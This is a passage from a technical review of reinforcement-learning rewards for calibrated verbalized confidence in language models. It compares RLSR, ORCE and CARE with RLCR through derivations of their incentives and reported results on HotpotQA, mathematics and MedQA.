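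Other systems rank first and calibrate afterwards. *Ranking and Calibrating Click Attributed Purchases in Performance Display Advertising* does so because purchases are so rare that their probabilities are hard to model directly. Menon and colleagues also train with a ranking loss and then apply isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from scores to outcomes. The curve can merge neighboring scores but cannot reverse their order or split ties, so this method needs a model whose confidence already varies.

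The options were compared using linear models on two datasets. One concerned errors in following up hospital laboratory results. The other, GCAT, was a classification task in which only 30% of the positive examples had labels.

| Method | Hospital: squared error | AUROC | GCAT: squared error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0458 | 0.7066 | 0.0579 | 0.9836 |
| Logistic regression, then isotonic | 0.0461 | 0.7066 | 0.0423 | 0.9836 |
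| Combined regression and ranking | 0.0461 | 0.7045 | 0.0557 | 0.9825 |
| Ranking loss, then isotonic | 0.0460 | 0.7081 | 0.0419 | 0.9831 |

The ranking losses hardly affected how well the methods ranked examples. Logistic regression, which minimizes the log score and never compares two examples, had the best AUROC on GCAT and was within 0.002 of the best on the hospital data. Calibrating after training mattered more, at least on GCAT, where it cut the squared error of logistic regression by about a quarter. On a third dataset, about whom to contact in a donation campaign, all the methods had AUROCs between 0.6157 and 0.6162, but ranking followed by isotonic regression raised $13,671, compared with $13,338 for logistic regression and $13,250 for the combined loss.

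These results do not transfer directly to verbalized confidence. Training a linear model on fixed inputs is a convex problem, so ordinary optimization can get close to the minimum. A language model trained by reinforcement learning has to find better confidence values by sampling them, and may stop far from the minimum.

### How much ranking a proper score guarantees

Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, explains why logistic regression ranks so well. The explanation uses regret, the amount by which a score falls short of the best achievable. For AUROC, the regret has an exact formula. Draw two answers at random, with chances $p$ and $p'$ of being correct. Then

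$$\text{AUROC regret}=\frac{1}{2\pi(1-\pi)}\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\,|p-p'|\,\bigl(\mathbf 1[\text{wrong order}]+\tfrac12\mathbf 1[\text{tie}]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

When confidence is constant, every pair ties, and the regret is $\mathbb E|p-p'|/\bigl(4\pi(1-\pi)\bigr)$. In the running example the average $|p-p'|$ is 0.3, so the regret is 0.3/0.96 = 0.3125, the difference between 0.5 and 0.8125.

Agarwal then bounds this regret by the regret of any strongly proper loss, a class in which a misstatement always costs at least a fixed multiple of its square. The log, Brier and spherical scores all belong to it. For the Brier score, the bound is

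$$\text{AUROC regret}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{\text{Brier regret}}}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

As the Brier score approaches its best possible value, AUROC must approach its own. A ranking term is therefore unnecessary with enough data, a flexible enough model and successful optimization.

The square root makes the guarantee weak at realistic distances from the optimum. With a base rate of 0.6, guaranteeing an AUROC within 0.05 of the best requires a Brier score within 0.00014 of the best. The true relation is less extreme than the bound but has the same shape, as in the earlier case where constant confidence lost only 0.0025 in Brier score but 0.052 in AUROC. A model's Brier score can therefore be close to the best possible before the model has learned any discrimination.

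## Rewards set by an answer's rank in the batch

Training can reward a ranking metric directly rather than rely on a good Brier score to produce a good ranking. Luo and colleagues do this with AURC, the error rate when only the most confident answers are kept, averaged over every share that could be kept. Their method, Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), replaces both the correctness reward and the scoring rule with a single reward that depends on whether the answer is right and where its confidence ranks among all the answers in the batch. The confidence value affects the reward only through this rank.

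### AURC as a weighted count of errors

In a batch of $N$ answers, a wrong answer adds $1/i$ to the error rate of the $i$ most confident answers whenever it is among them. The most confident answer is in all $N$ of these sets, so an error there adds the most in total, while the least confident answer is only in the full batch.

Let $r$ be an answer's rank in ascending order of confidence, so that the most confident answer has $r=N$. The answer belongs to the sets of size $N-r+1$ and above. If it is wrong, its total contribution is

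$$\alpha_r=\frac1{N-r+1}+\dots+\frac1N=H_N-H_{N-r}$$

where $H_k=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k$ and $H_0=0$. AURC is then a weighted count of errors:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_{r_i}(1-y_i)$$

For a batch of four answers, the weights are as follows:

| Rank | Sizes of the sets that include the answer | Weight α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least confident) | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.08 |
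| 4 (most confident) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.08 |

AURC is 2.08/4 = 0.52 if the only error is the most confident answer, and 0.06 if it is the least confident. The weights add up to $N$, so their average is 1. In a large batch they are close to $-\ln(1-r/N)$, which is 0.69 at the median and 2.3 at the 90th percentile. In Luo and colleagues' batches of 1,536 answers, the most confident answer has a weight of 7.9.

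### Why correct answers need a reward too

The obvious way to turn this into a reward is to penalize each wrong answer by its weight and give each correct answer zero, whatever its rank. Luo and colleagues point out that correct answers then get no signal. The reward treats a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer, and it doesn't encourage a wide gap between the confidence of right and wrong answers.

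A short calculation, which Luo and colleagues do not make, suggests a worse problem. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $-(1-p)\alpha$, which is highest at the lowest rank for any $p$ below 1. Even an answer with a 0.9 probability of being correct would therefore gain from lower confidence, and the whole batch could end up tied at zero.

RLSR uses a signed version:

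$$R_i=\begin{cases}+\alpha_{r_i}&\text{if the answer is correct}\\-\alpha_{r_i}&\text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Since the weights add up to $N$, these rewards add up to $N(1-2\,\mathrm{AURC})$. The batch total is therefore highest when AURC is lowest, as with the unsigned version. Only the division of that total among the answers has changed. Luo and colleagues trained a model with each reward on 6,000 HotpotQA questions. The signed version produced a larger confidence gap between right and wrong answers on both the training and held-out questions.

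Tied answers can each get the average of their weights. If a model gives every answer in the batch the same confidence, every weight is then 1, and the model gets an ordinary correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

### Ranking in a pool of 1,536 answers

AURC is defined over a whole dataset, but each training step uses only one batch. Luo and colleagues sample 32 rollouts for each of 48 questions, sort all 1,536 by confidence and compute the weights from that order. GRPO then subtracts the mean reward of each question's 32 rollouts. The main experiments don't divide by the standard deviation, and doing so raised AURC on HotpotQA from 0.44 to 0.46.

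Pooling answers from different questions gives RLSR a training signal even when the answers to one question are all right or all wrong, cases where pairwise losses within a question give none. If all 32 answers to a question are wrong, those with higher confidence rank higher in the pool and are penalized more, so training lowers the model's confidence on that question. If all 32 are right, the same comparison raises it.

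### What one answer gains from a higher rank

The following derivation is this report's own. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward at rank $r$ is

$$p\,\alpha_r-(1-p)\,\alpha_r=(2p-1)\,\alpha_r$$

The weight rises with rank, so an answer gains from every step up if its chance of being correct is above 0.5, and from every step down if it is below 0.5. This expression allows an answer with a 0.6 chance to rank above one with a 0.9 chance.

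The batch total does favor the right order. With no ties, $\sum_i(2p_i-1)\alpha_{r_i}$ is greatest when the largest weights go to the answers with the largest $p$. The trouble is that RLSR credits each rollout only with its own reward. Suppose four answers have chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the third jumps from rank 2 to the top:

| Chance of being correct | Rank before | Expected reward | Rank after | Expected reward |
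|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1.67 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.43 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.15 | 1 | −0.15 |
| Total | | 2.07 | | 1.37 |

The answer that moved up gains 0.30, and the two it passed lose a total of 1.00. A policy gradient on the batch total would count that loss against the answer that moved up, but RLSR counts it against the two that moved down. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't help, because it doesn't add the other answers' losses to the reward of the answer that caused them.

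If RLSR did count both changes, one step up from rank $r$, past an answer with chance $p'$, would be worth

$$\frac{2(p-p')}{N-r}$$

This is positive only if the rising answer is more likely to be correct than the other, the condition the simplified AUROC reward met in the previous section. With RLSR's own credit, the threshold is instead one half, as it was when the simplified AUROC reward averaged the points by class.

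Constant confidence can therefore persist in the same way. Suppose a batch has 100 answers, half with a 0.9 chance of being correct and half with a 0.6 chance, all tied at a confidence of 1. A weaker answer receives an average reward of 0.2, which falls to almost zero if its confidence is lowered so that it ranks last. The other 99 answers gain about 0.5 in total, so AURC improves, but the reward for the answer that moved doesn't include that gain.

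This problem does not arise in the running example, because the two groups' chances, 0.9 and 0.3, lie on opposite sides of one half. RLSR would push the easy answers to the top and the hard ones to the bottom.

Two things could weaken this incentive's effect in practice. First, at a given rank, the push on confidence is proportional to $2p-1$, so an answer with a 0.9 chance of being correct gets four times the push of one with a 0.6 chance. If training stops early enough, confidence may therefore follow $p$, even though the incentive would eventually push it to 1 for both answers. Second, the model's estimate of $p$ is inexact, and the model has to state confidence in numbers it already sometimes writes.

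The reward for attempting hard questions is also weak. At a given rank, a correct answer earns $2\alpha$ more than a wrong one, and at the bottom of a batch of 1,536 this difference is about 0.001. When a model's confidence is low, a better attempt therefore adds almost nothing to its reward unless its confidence also rises. Under RLCR, an honest attempt with a 0.3 chance of being correct earns 0.09 more on average than a deliberate error. Luo and colleagues found that RLSR's overall error rate was comparable to or slightly higher than those of correctness-only training and RLCR, so any loss of effort was small in their runs.

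### Better ranking, worse calibration

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the version of HotpotQA with missing passages and separately on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The in-domain columns average two test sets for HotpotQA and three for mathematics. The last two columns average test sets from other domains.

| Training | Method | In-domain: AURC | ECE | Accuracy of most confident 10% | Other domains: AURC | ECE |
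|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (untrained) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA | RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | None (untrained) | 0.41 | 0.40 | 58.9% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 0.28 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
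| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.26 | 0.12 | 76.7% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | RLSR | 0.24 | 0.18 | 78.8% | 0.45 | 0.34 |

RLSR had the best AURC in all four comparisons, and RLCR had the best ECE. One would expect this trade-off from a reward that ignores the level of confidence.

Most of RLSR's in-domain gain over RLCR came from questions like those in training. On HotpotQA with missing passages, AURC was 0.44 for RLSR and 0.55 for RLCR. On the original HotpotQA, with every supporting passage present, the scores were much closer, at 0.44 and 0.46, and RLCR was slightly more accurate on the tenth of answers it was most confident in. The mathematics results have a similar pattern. RLSR had the better AURC on held-out problems from the training collection (0.24 against 0.32), but RLCR did better on MATH-500 (0.33 against 0.36).

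The size of the advantage also depends on how the experiments are run. With five random seeds and some randomness in the sampled answers, RLSR's in-domain AURC after HotpotQA training was 0.478 and RLCR's was 0.509, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012. That lead is clear but less than half the lead in the table. On four of the other test sets, where a language model graded the answers, RLSR's AURC was 0.46 and RLCR's was 0.50 with the original grader, Llama-3.1-8B, but the scores were 0.59 and 0.60 when gpt-oss-20b graded the same answers. When Luo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen, RLSR's lead over RLCR was 0.02, both in-domain and elsewhere.

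### Confidence on matched answers

Because higher accuracy also lowers AURC, Luo and colleagues controlled for it by looking only at HotpotQA questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. They compared mean confidence:

| Mean confidence | Correctness only | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

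The correctness-only model has collapsed to a high default confidence, and the RLCR model has nearly collapsed to the base rate. The RLCR model's in-domain ECE of 0.05 means its average confidence was within five points of its accuracy, but it gave correct answers only slightly more confidence than wrong ones.

For a calibrated model, the gap has a direct meaning. Murphy's decomposition implies that

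$$\mathbb E[c\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb E[c\mid\text{wrong}]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

The right-hand side is the resolution divided by the uncertainty, which is the share of the constant's Brier score that the model has removed. In the running example, the 0.9/0.3 model has a gap of 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. A gap of 0.06 would mean that the model had removed only 6%. The formula is only a rough guide here because the matched questions are a selected group, but RLCR's accuracy at different levels of coverage agrees with it. RLCR's most confident tenth of in-domain answers was 53.5% correct and its most confident half was 50.4% correct, compared with 66.0% and 57.2% for RLSR.

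This near-collapse is specific to one RLCR training run. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and used the full range of confidence. Luo and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and made one pass through the data, and their models seem to have learned less. Their correctness-only model stated a confidence near 1 and had an ECE of 0.51 on the original HotpotQA, which implies an accuracy of about 49%. Damani and colleagues reported 63% for their correctness-only model, which started from the same base model. RLSR may therefore have an advantage mainly when training is short, since RLCR's incentive to discriminate is small and slow to take effect.

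RLSR's wrong answers had a mean confidence of 0.52, so a user who took the scores literally would trust the model too much. A rule fitted after training could lower the scores without changing their ranking. Luo and colleagues tried one such rule, temperature scaling, but only on the model trained with the correctness reward alone, whose scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

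### Smaller batches and other confidence signals

A smaller pool gives a noisier estimate of each answer's rank in the full dataset. Luo and colleagues varied the number of questions per batch and the number of rollouts per question, training on HotpotQA each time. The table gives AURC:

| Questions | Rollouts per question | Pool | HotpotQA | Mathematics (2 sets) | Other domains (4 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
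| 48 | 32 | 1,536 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 32 | 512 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 48 | 16 | 768 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 16 | 512 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

On HotpotQA and the four non-mathematical sets, pool size made little difference. On mathematics, cutting the batch from 48 questions to 32 raised AURC from 0.30 to 0.49, well above RLCR's 0.37 with the full batch. Noisy ranks are an unlikely cause, because two settings with the same pool size, 512, gave 0.50 and 0.39. Luo and colleagues suggest that smaller batches lead to more updates over the same data, which make the model lose some of its mathematical ability. But the two runs with 32 questions per batch should have had the same number of updates, and they gave 0.49 and 0.39. With what appears to be one run per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance. Luo and colleagues did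 not test whether smaller batches also raise RLCR's AURC.

Because RLSR uses only ranks, it can use any score that orders the answers. Luo and colleagues retrained the model with two alternatives to verbalized confidence. With average token log-probability, RLSR and RLCR tied on HotpotQA at 0.47. With self-consistency, where confidence is the share of eight sampled responses that agree with the main answer, RLSR scored 0.35 and RLCR 0.42.

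The correctness-only model scored 0.37 with self-consistency and no confidence training, well below the 0.44 of RLSR with verbalized confidence. RLSR's practical advantage is that it needs only one response per question, while self-consistency needs eight.

### A 75% accuracy target on medical questions

Luo and colleagues also tested the HotpotQA-trained models as a user might deploy them, on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA). All three models were right on 57% to 59% of the questions. The aim was to reach at least 75% accuracy by answering only the questions on which a model's confidence was high enough. Luo and colleagues picked the lowest confidence threshold that met this target on 1,272 validation questions and applied it to 1,273 test questions.

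| | Correctness only | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | none met the target | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Validation coverage | n/a | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Validation accuracy | 66.6% at best | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| Test coverage | n/a | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Test accuracy | n/a | 72.2% | 78.9% |

RLSR was the only method to meet the target on the test questions, but it did so by declining 97% of them. It answered only about 38 questions and got 30 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 64% to 89%. RLCR answered only about 18 and got 13 right, and one more correct answer would have put it above the target too.

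RLSR's threshold was already 1.0, the highest possible confidence, so a user who wanted 90% accuracy could not have raised it. RLSR's incentive would eventually push every promising answer to 1.0, but it had not yet done so. Only 3% of the answers had that confidence, although the model got more than half of the questions right.

The low coverage also reflects the choice of AURC. A model can improve its AURC through gains in the middle of the curve, which don't help a user who needs a low error rate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and propose maximizing coverage at a chosen error rate as future work.

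### ORCE and the effect on the whole ranking

A reward can also depend on how a confidence score affects the whole ranking. *ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reward and keeps confidence training separate from the answers. It first generates an answer, then estimates confidence for that fixed question and answer. ORCE estimates a response's chance of being correct by sampling several completions from the model. Training then encourages higher confidence for responses with a higher estimated chance.

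According to Rodriguez and Rohrbach, ORCE trains its separate confidence model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. ORCE chooses the preferred output by how much it contributes to the correlation between the ranking of confidences and the estimated rates of correctness.

Suppose four answers have estimated rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The confidence model gives the first, second and fourth answers confidences of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, and gives the third either 0.50 or 0.80. With 0.50, the two rankings agree, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1. With 0.80, the third answer ranks above the second in confidence, and the correlation falls to 0.8. The output of 0.50 would therefore be the preferred one in the pair.

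This avoids RLSR's problem with 0.5. When an answer moves up past its neighbor in the ranking, the correlation rises only if that answer has the higher rate of correctness, even when both rates are well above 0.5. Constant confidence provides no ranking to correlate, and separating any two answers in the right order improves on it. ORCE still needs the confidence model to produce different numbers to choose between, so a model that always writes 0.9 would give it no useful pairs.

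Rodriguez and Rohrbach object that one prediction has little effect on a statistic computed over a whole set, which weakens the learning signal. This matters less for preference pairs than for rewards, because standard DPO uses only which output is better, not by how much. Small differences are still a problem, since errors in the estimated rates can easily reverse them and make the wrong output the preferred one.

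Li and colleagues report that ORCE improved calibration and the prediction of errors on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, while largely preserving accuracy. The preserved accuracy is expected because the confidence training does not act directly on how the model generates answers. The better calibration is harder to credit to the ranking objective, since lowering every confidence by 0.1 leaves a rank correlation unchanged. But when Rodriguez and Rohrbach independently re-tested RLSR and a version of ORCE on mathematics, both had a worse in-domain AURC than RLCR.

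## Rewards set by a shared abstention threshold, with bonuses for varied scores

A lower AURC does not guarantee more coverage at the error rate a user can tolerate. Rodriguez and Rohrbach therefore train for coverage at risk directly, with Cross-Question Abstention Reward Estimation (CARE). For each of several error tolerances, CARE finds the confidence threshold that a user with that tolerance would choose. It then rewards correct answers for having confidence above the threshold and wrong answers for having confidence below it.

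### Finding the threshold

In the mathematics runs, each processor samples 32 rollouts for each of 12 questions. CARE pools these 384 answers, drops any with an invalid format and sorts the rest by confidence. For each of seven tolerances *r* (0, 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25%), it looks for the lowest threshold τ at which the accepted answers have an error rate of at most *r*.

Suppose a pool contains only ten answers:

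| Confidence | Answer | Error rate if the user accepts this answer and all above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 0% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 33% |
| 0.75 | right | 25% |
| 0.70 | right | 20% |
| 0.60 | right | 17% |
| 0.50 | wrong | 29% |
| 0.40 | right | 25% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 33% |
| 0.20 | wrong | 40% |

At zero tolerance, τ is 0.90 and coverage is 20%. At a tolerance of 20%, τ is 0.60 and coverage is 60%. At 25%, τ is 0.40 and coverage is 80%.

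An answer with confidence $c$ and correctness $y$ then gets the following reward for each tolerance:

$$R_r=(2y-1)\,\mathrm{sign}(c-\tau)\,|c-\tau|^2$$

With τ at 0.5, a right answer with confidence 0.7 earns 0.2² = 0.04, and one with confidence 0.3 loses 0.04. The signs are reversed for wrong answers. The same answer can gain at one tolerance and lose at another. In the pool above, the wrong answer with confidence 0.80 earns 0.01 at zero tolerance because it is below that threshold. It is above the other two thresholds, so it loses 0.04 at a tolerance of 20% and 0.16 at 25%.

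### Two bonuses for variety

Coverage at a strict tolerance depends on small differences in confidence among the most confident answers, and models that write mostly 0.8 and 0.9 cannot express them. CARE adds two bonuses that depend only on which confidence values the model uses, not on whether its answers are right.

The entropy bonus divides the scale from 0 to 1 into $B=100$ equal bins. If a share $m$ of the pool is in the same bin as the answer, the bonus is

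$$R_{\text{ent}}=\max(-1,\;1-Bm)$$

CARE squares this value and keeps its sign. The uniqueness bonus counts the answers in the pool, $n$ out of $N$, whose confidence is within 0.01 of the answer's own:

$$R_{\text{uniq}}=1-\frac{2n}{N}$$

In a pool of 384, an even spread would put about four answers in each bin. An answer alone in its bin gets an entropy bonus of 0.55 after squaring, and an answer in a bin of eight or more gets −1. The entropy bonus is therefore the same in a bin of eight as in a bin of 200, but the uniqueness bonus is about 0.96 in the first and −0.04 in the second.

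### The full objective

CARE combines these terms with rewards for a valid format and a correct answer, and with RLCR's squared error:

$$R=0.5\,R_{\text{format}}+0.5\,y+0.1\bigl(1-(c-y)^2\bigr)+\frac{0.1}{7}\sum_rR_r+0.1\,R_{\text{uniq}}+0.1\,R_{\text{ent}}$$

The squared error is weighted one fifth as heavily, relative to correctness, as it is in RLCR. Rodriguez and Rohrbach keep it for consistency with earlier methods and because it may steady training early on, when the thresholds are noisy.

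They warn that raising the weight on the coverage rewards carelessly can teach the model to give terrible answers with confidence 0. The formula shows where this starts. Let $w$ be the total weight on the coverage rewards and τ a typical threshold. Compared with a deliberate error at confidence 0, an honest attempt with a chance $p$ of being right, also at confidence 0, earns on average

$$p\,(0.4-2w\tau^2)$$

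more. At CARE's weight of 0.1 this is positive for any threshold. At 0.2 it falls to zero when τ is 1, and above 0.2 a deliberate error on a hard question pays whenever the thresholds are high enough.

### The pull towards 0 and 1

Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that rewards such as RLCR push confidence to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and that a shared threshold avoids this. Their description of RLCR is correct for a single outcome but not on average, because squared error is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is lowest when the confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right.

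CARE's threshold reward, by contrast, does favor the extremes. If τ is fixed, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of

$$(2p-1)\,\mathrm{sign}(c-\tau)\,|c-\tau|^2$$

When $p$ is above one half, the expected reward rises with $c$ until $c$ reaches 1. When $p$ is below one half, it is highest at $c = 0$. The factor $2p-1$ also appears in RLSR's incentive. Using several tolerances does not change the result, because the expected reward changes with $c$ in the same direction at each one.

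The threshold reward also does little to correct constant confidence. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and 90% of its answers are right. At tolerances of 10% and above, τ is 0.6, and raising one answer's confidence to 0.61 changes that answer's reward by at most 0.0001. If only 60% of the answers are right, no threshold meets any of the seven tolerances, so the formula leaves τ undefined.

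The bonuses do discourage a model from giving every answer the same confidence. If all 384 answers in a pool share one confidence value and one of them is changed to an unused value at least 0.02 away, that answer's weighted bonuses rise by about 0.35. But the gain is the same whether the answer is right or wrong and whether its confidence goes up or down, so a model could earn it by writing random numbers.

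### How variety can produce an order

The bonuses and the threshold reward together can put answers in the right order, although neither does so alone. Let $g(c)$ be the average of $\mathrm{sign}(c-\tau)|c-\tau|^2$ over the tolerances, which increases with $c$. Let $b(c)$ be the weighted bonus available at confidence $c$, given the rest of the pool. Without the squared error, an answer's average reward is $w(2p-1)g(c)+b(c)$.

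Suppose answers A and B have each settled at their best confidence, so neither would gain by taking the other's. Adding these two conditions cancels the bonuses and leaves

$$2w\,(p_A-p_B)\bigl(g(c_A)-g(c_B)\bigr)\ge0$$

If answer A is more likely to be right than answer B, A's confidence is therefore at least as high as B's. Without the bonuses, both can meet this condition with a confidence of 1. When the bonuses are added, an answer earns a smaller bonus if many others share its confidence value, and the answers less likely to be right give up the least reward by moving to a different value.

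For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, strong answers have a 0.9 chance of being correct, weak answers have a 0.6 chance, and all are given a confidence of 1. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 reduces the weighted reward by 0.8 × 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.0128 for a strong answer and by 0.2 × 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.0032 for a weak one. If the bonuses are 0.01 higher at 0.8 than at 1, only the weak answers gain from the change.

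Spreading out the confidence scores makes them less reliable as probabilities. An even spread has a mean of 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, so a model that is right 73% of the time would be underconfident by 23 points on average. The squared-error term has a low weight, so it limits this only slightly.

### Results with Qwen2.5-7B

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with numerical answers and, separately, on HotpotQA. For RLCR and correctness-only training, they used the models that Damani and colleagues had released. They trained the models for the other baselines themselves, including the two variants from Xuan and colleagues and BC-Beta from Wu and colleagues.

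The in-domain results after mathematics training are averages over three test sets: held-out problems from the training collection, MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K. The results for other domains come from five sets of knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Trained on mathematics | In-domain: C@5 | AURC | Accuracy | Other domains: C@5 | AURC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0% | 0.310 | 70.3% | 0% | 0.501 | 49.5% |
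| Separate classifier | 33.6% | 0.128 | 73.7% | 1.5% | 0.452 | 52.5% |
| RLCR | 0.8% | 0.193 | 73.1% | 4.9% | 0.387 | 56.6% |
| RLCR after supervised training | 0% | 0.163 | 72.0% | 0% | 0.420 | 50.0% |
| RLCR, one-third weight | 0% | 0.206 | 71.8% | 0.1% | 0.417 | 51.3% |
| MSCR | 0% | 0.192 | 72.0% | 7.0% | 0.377 | 56.7% |
| BC-Beta | 0% | 0.176 | 71.8% | 11.6% | 0.376 | 55.7% |
| RLSR, adapted | 0% | 0.217 | 72.7% | 0% | 0.510 | 43.9% |
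| ORCE, adapted | 0% | 0.236 | 75.0% | 0% | 0.409 | 56.8% |
| CARE | 42.4% | 0.125 | 73.1% | 15.9% | 0.377 | 53.6% |

CARE had the highest C@5 both in-domain and on the other domains. Its in-domain AURC was slightly better than the separate classifier's. On the other domains, CARE was three points less accurate than RLCR, and its AURC was no better than MSCR's or BC-Beta's.

After HotpotQA training, the in-domain test is the original HotpotQA with every passage present, which explains the high accuracy. The out-of-domain tests use six datasets, two of them mathematical.

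| Trained on HotpotQA | In-domain: C@5 | AURC | Accuracy | Other domains: C@5 | AURC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0% | 0.123 | 87.7% | 0% | 0.460 | 53.9% |
| Separate classifier | 14.2% | 0.065 | 87.7% | 6.0% | 0.420 | 53.9% |
| RLCR | 34.7% | 0.061 | 86.1% | 12.3% | 0.366 | 56.2% |
| RLCR, one-third weight | 0% | 0.064 | 85.8% | 16.5% | 0.356 | 57.3% |
| MSCR | 0% | 0.072 | 87.0% | 14.8% | 0.362 | 56.0% |
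| BC-Beta | 0.1% | 0.072 | 81.9% | 14.8% | 0.305 | 63.4% |
| RLSR, adapted | 0% | 0.086 | 86.6% | 14.5% | 0.377 | 58.8% |
| ORCE, adapted | 0% | 0.107 | 85.6% | 14.9% | 0.385 | 55.2% |
| CARE | 74.7% | 0.044 | 87.6% | 23.6% | 0.332 | 58.0% |

Here CARE did better than RLCR in every column. BC-Beta had the best AURC on the other domains, partly because it was much more accurate there, but it was about six points less accurate than CARE on HotpotQA.

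Rodriguez and Rohrbach also report AUROC and ECE. They first recalibrated every model by fitting a scale and a shift to the log-odds of its confidence, using 1,000 mathematics or 500 HotpotQA training questions. The ECEs therefore measure the calibration error left after this simple correction, not the error in the confidences the models originally wrote.

| Training | Method | In-domain: AUROC | ECE | Other domains: AUROC | ECE |
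|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.678 | 0.087 | 0.615 | 0.257 |
| Mathematics | CARE | 0.837 | 0.125 | 0.673 | 0.221 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.788 | 0.019 | 0.677 | 0.274 |
| HotpotQA | CARE | 0.807 | 0.080 | 0.714 | 0.274 |

CARE discriminated better than RLCR in all four comparisons, but by a wide margin only on mathematics. RLCR remained better calibrated in-domain. On HotpotQA, the recalibrated Brier score was 0.098 for both models, and a constant confidence equal to CARE's accuracy would have scored 0.109.

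### What ties do to coverage at risk

C@5 can greatly magnify a difference between methods. On HotpotQA, CARE covered 40 points more than RLCR at a tolerance of 5%, although its AUROC was only 0.019 higher. At a tolerance of 10%, CARE covered 93.5% and RLCR covered 87.5%.

Ties cause much of this, because a threshold accepts or rejects tied answers together. Suppose a model gives 40 of 100 answers a confidence of 1.0, and three of them are wrong. Their error rate is 7.5%, so if accepting more answers only raises it, C@5 is zero. If the model instead splits them into 30 answers at 0.99 with one error and 10 at 0.98 with two, C@5 rises to 30%. If half of the other 60 answers are right and all 60 have a confidence of 0.5, AUROC rises only from 0.73 to 0.74.

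The penalty is fair in one respect, because the tied scores can't help a user find a safer subset, and picking at random from the group still gives an expected error rate of 7.5%. But a single error can change coverage abruptly. With two errors among the 40 tied answers, the user could accept all of them at a tolerance of 5%, while a third error would reduce coverage from 40% to zero. On the held-out mathematics problems, the correctness-only model wrote only four different confidence values. Every threshold that accepted any answers gave an error rate between 33.8% and 35.7%, so coverage was zero at every tolerance up to 30%.

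RLCR's near-zero C@5 on mathematics therefore doesn't mean its confidence was useless. At a tolerance of 25%, the RLCR model with prior supervised training covered 82.2% of the mathematics questions, close to CARE's 84.9%. The RLCR model without that training covered 61.4%. CARE still has a substantial lead on mathematics in AURC, which is less sensitive to where a tie falls, at 0.125 against 0.163 for the better RLCR model.

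Averaging across test sets adds another distortion. At a 10% tolerance, several methods had 33.3% coverage in mathematics, including correctness-only training, whose AUROC was below chance. A model gets this average if it answers all of one test set, presumably GSM8K, and none of the other two.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach also choose each threshold by checking which test answers are correct. A real user has to set the threshold beforehand, as Luo and colleagues did on the medical questions. A model with finer scores has more thresholds to choose from, so their method probably favors CARE a little.

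RLCR also had difficulty at the cautious end in an experiment by He and colleagues. They compared it, on a 30-billion-parameter model, with their own method, which puts the desired reliability in the prompt. The two methods had similar error rates at most levels of coverage, but RLCR could not reach the lowest levels that their method reached.

### Which terms matter

Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed parts of the reward one at a time and retrained the model on mathematics. In the row for zero tolerance alone, the other six coverage rewards are absent.

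| Reward | In-domain: C@5 | C@10 | AURC | Other domains: AURC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 42.4% | 52.9% | 0.125 | 0.377 | 53.6% |
| No squared error | 40.3% | 55.8% | 0.121 | 0.369 | 56.5% |
| Coverage at zero tolerance only | 33.1% | 54.2% | 0.127 | 0.368 | 53.7% |
| No coverage rewards | 16.3% | 33.3% | 0.193 | 0.415 | 55.7% |
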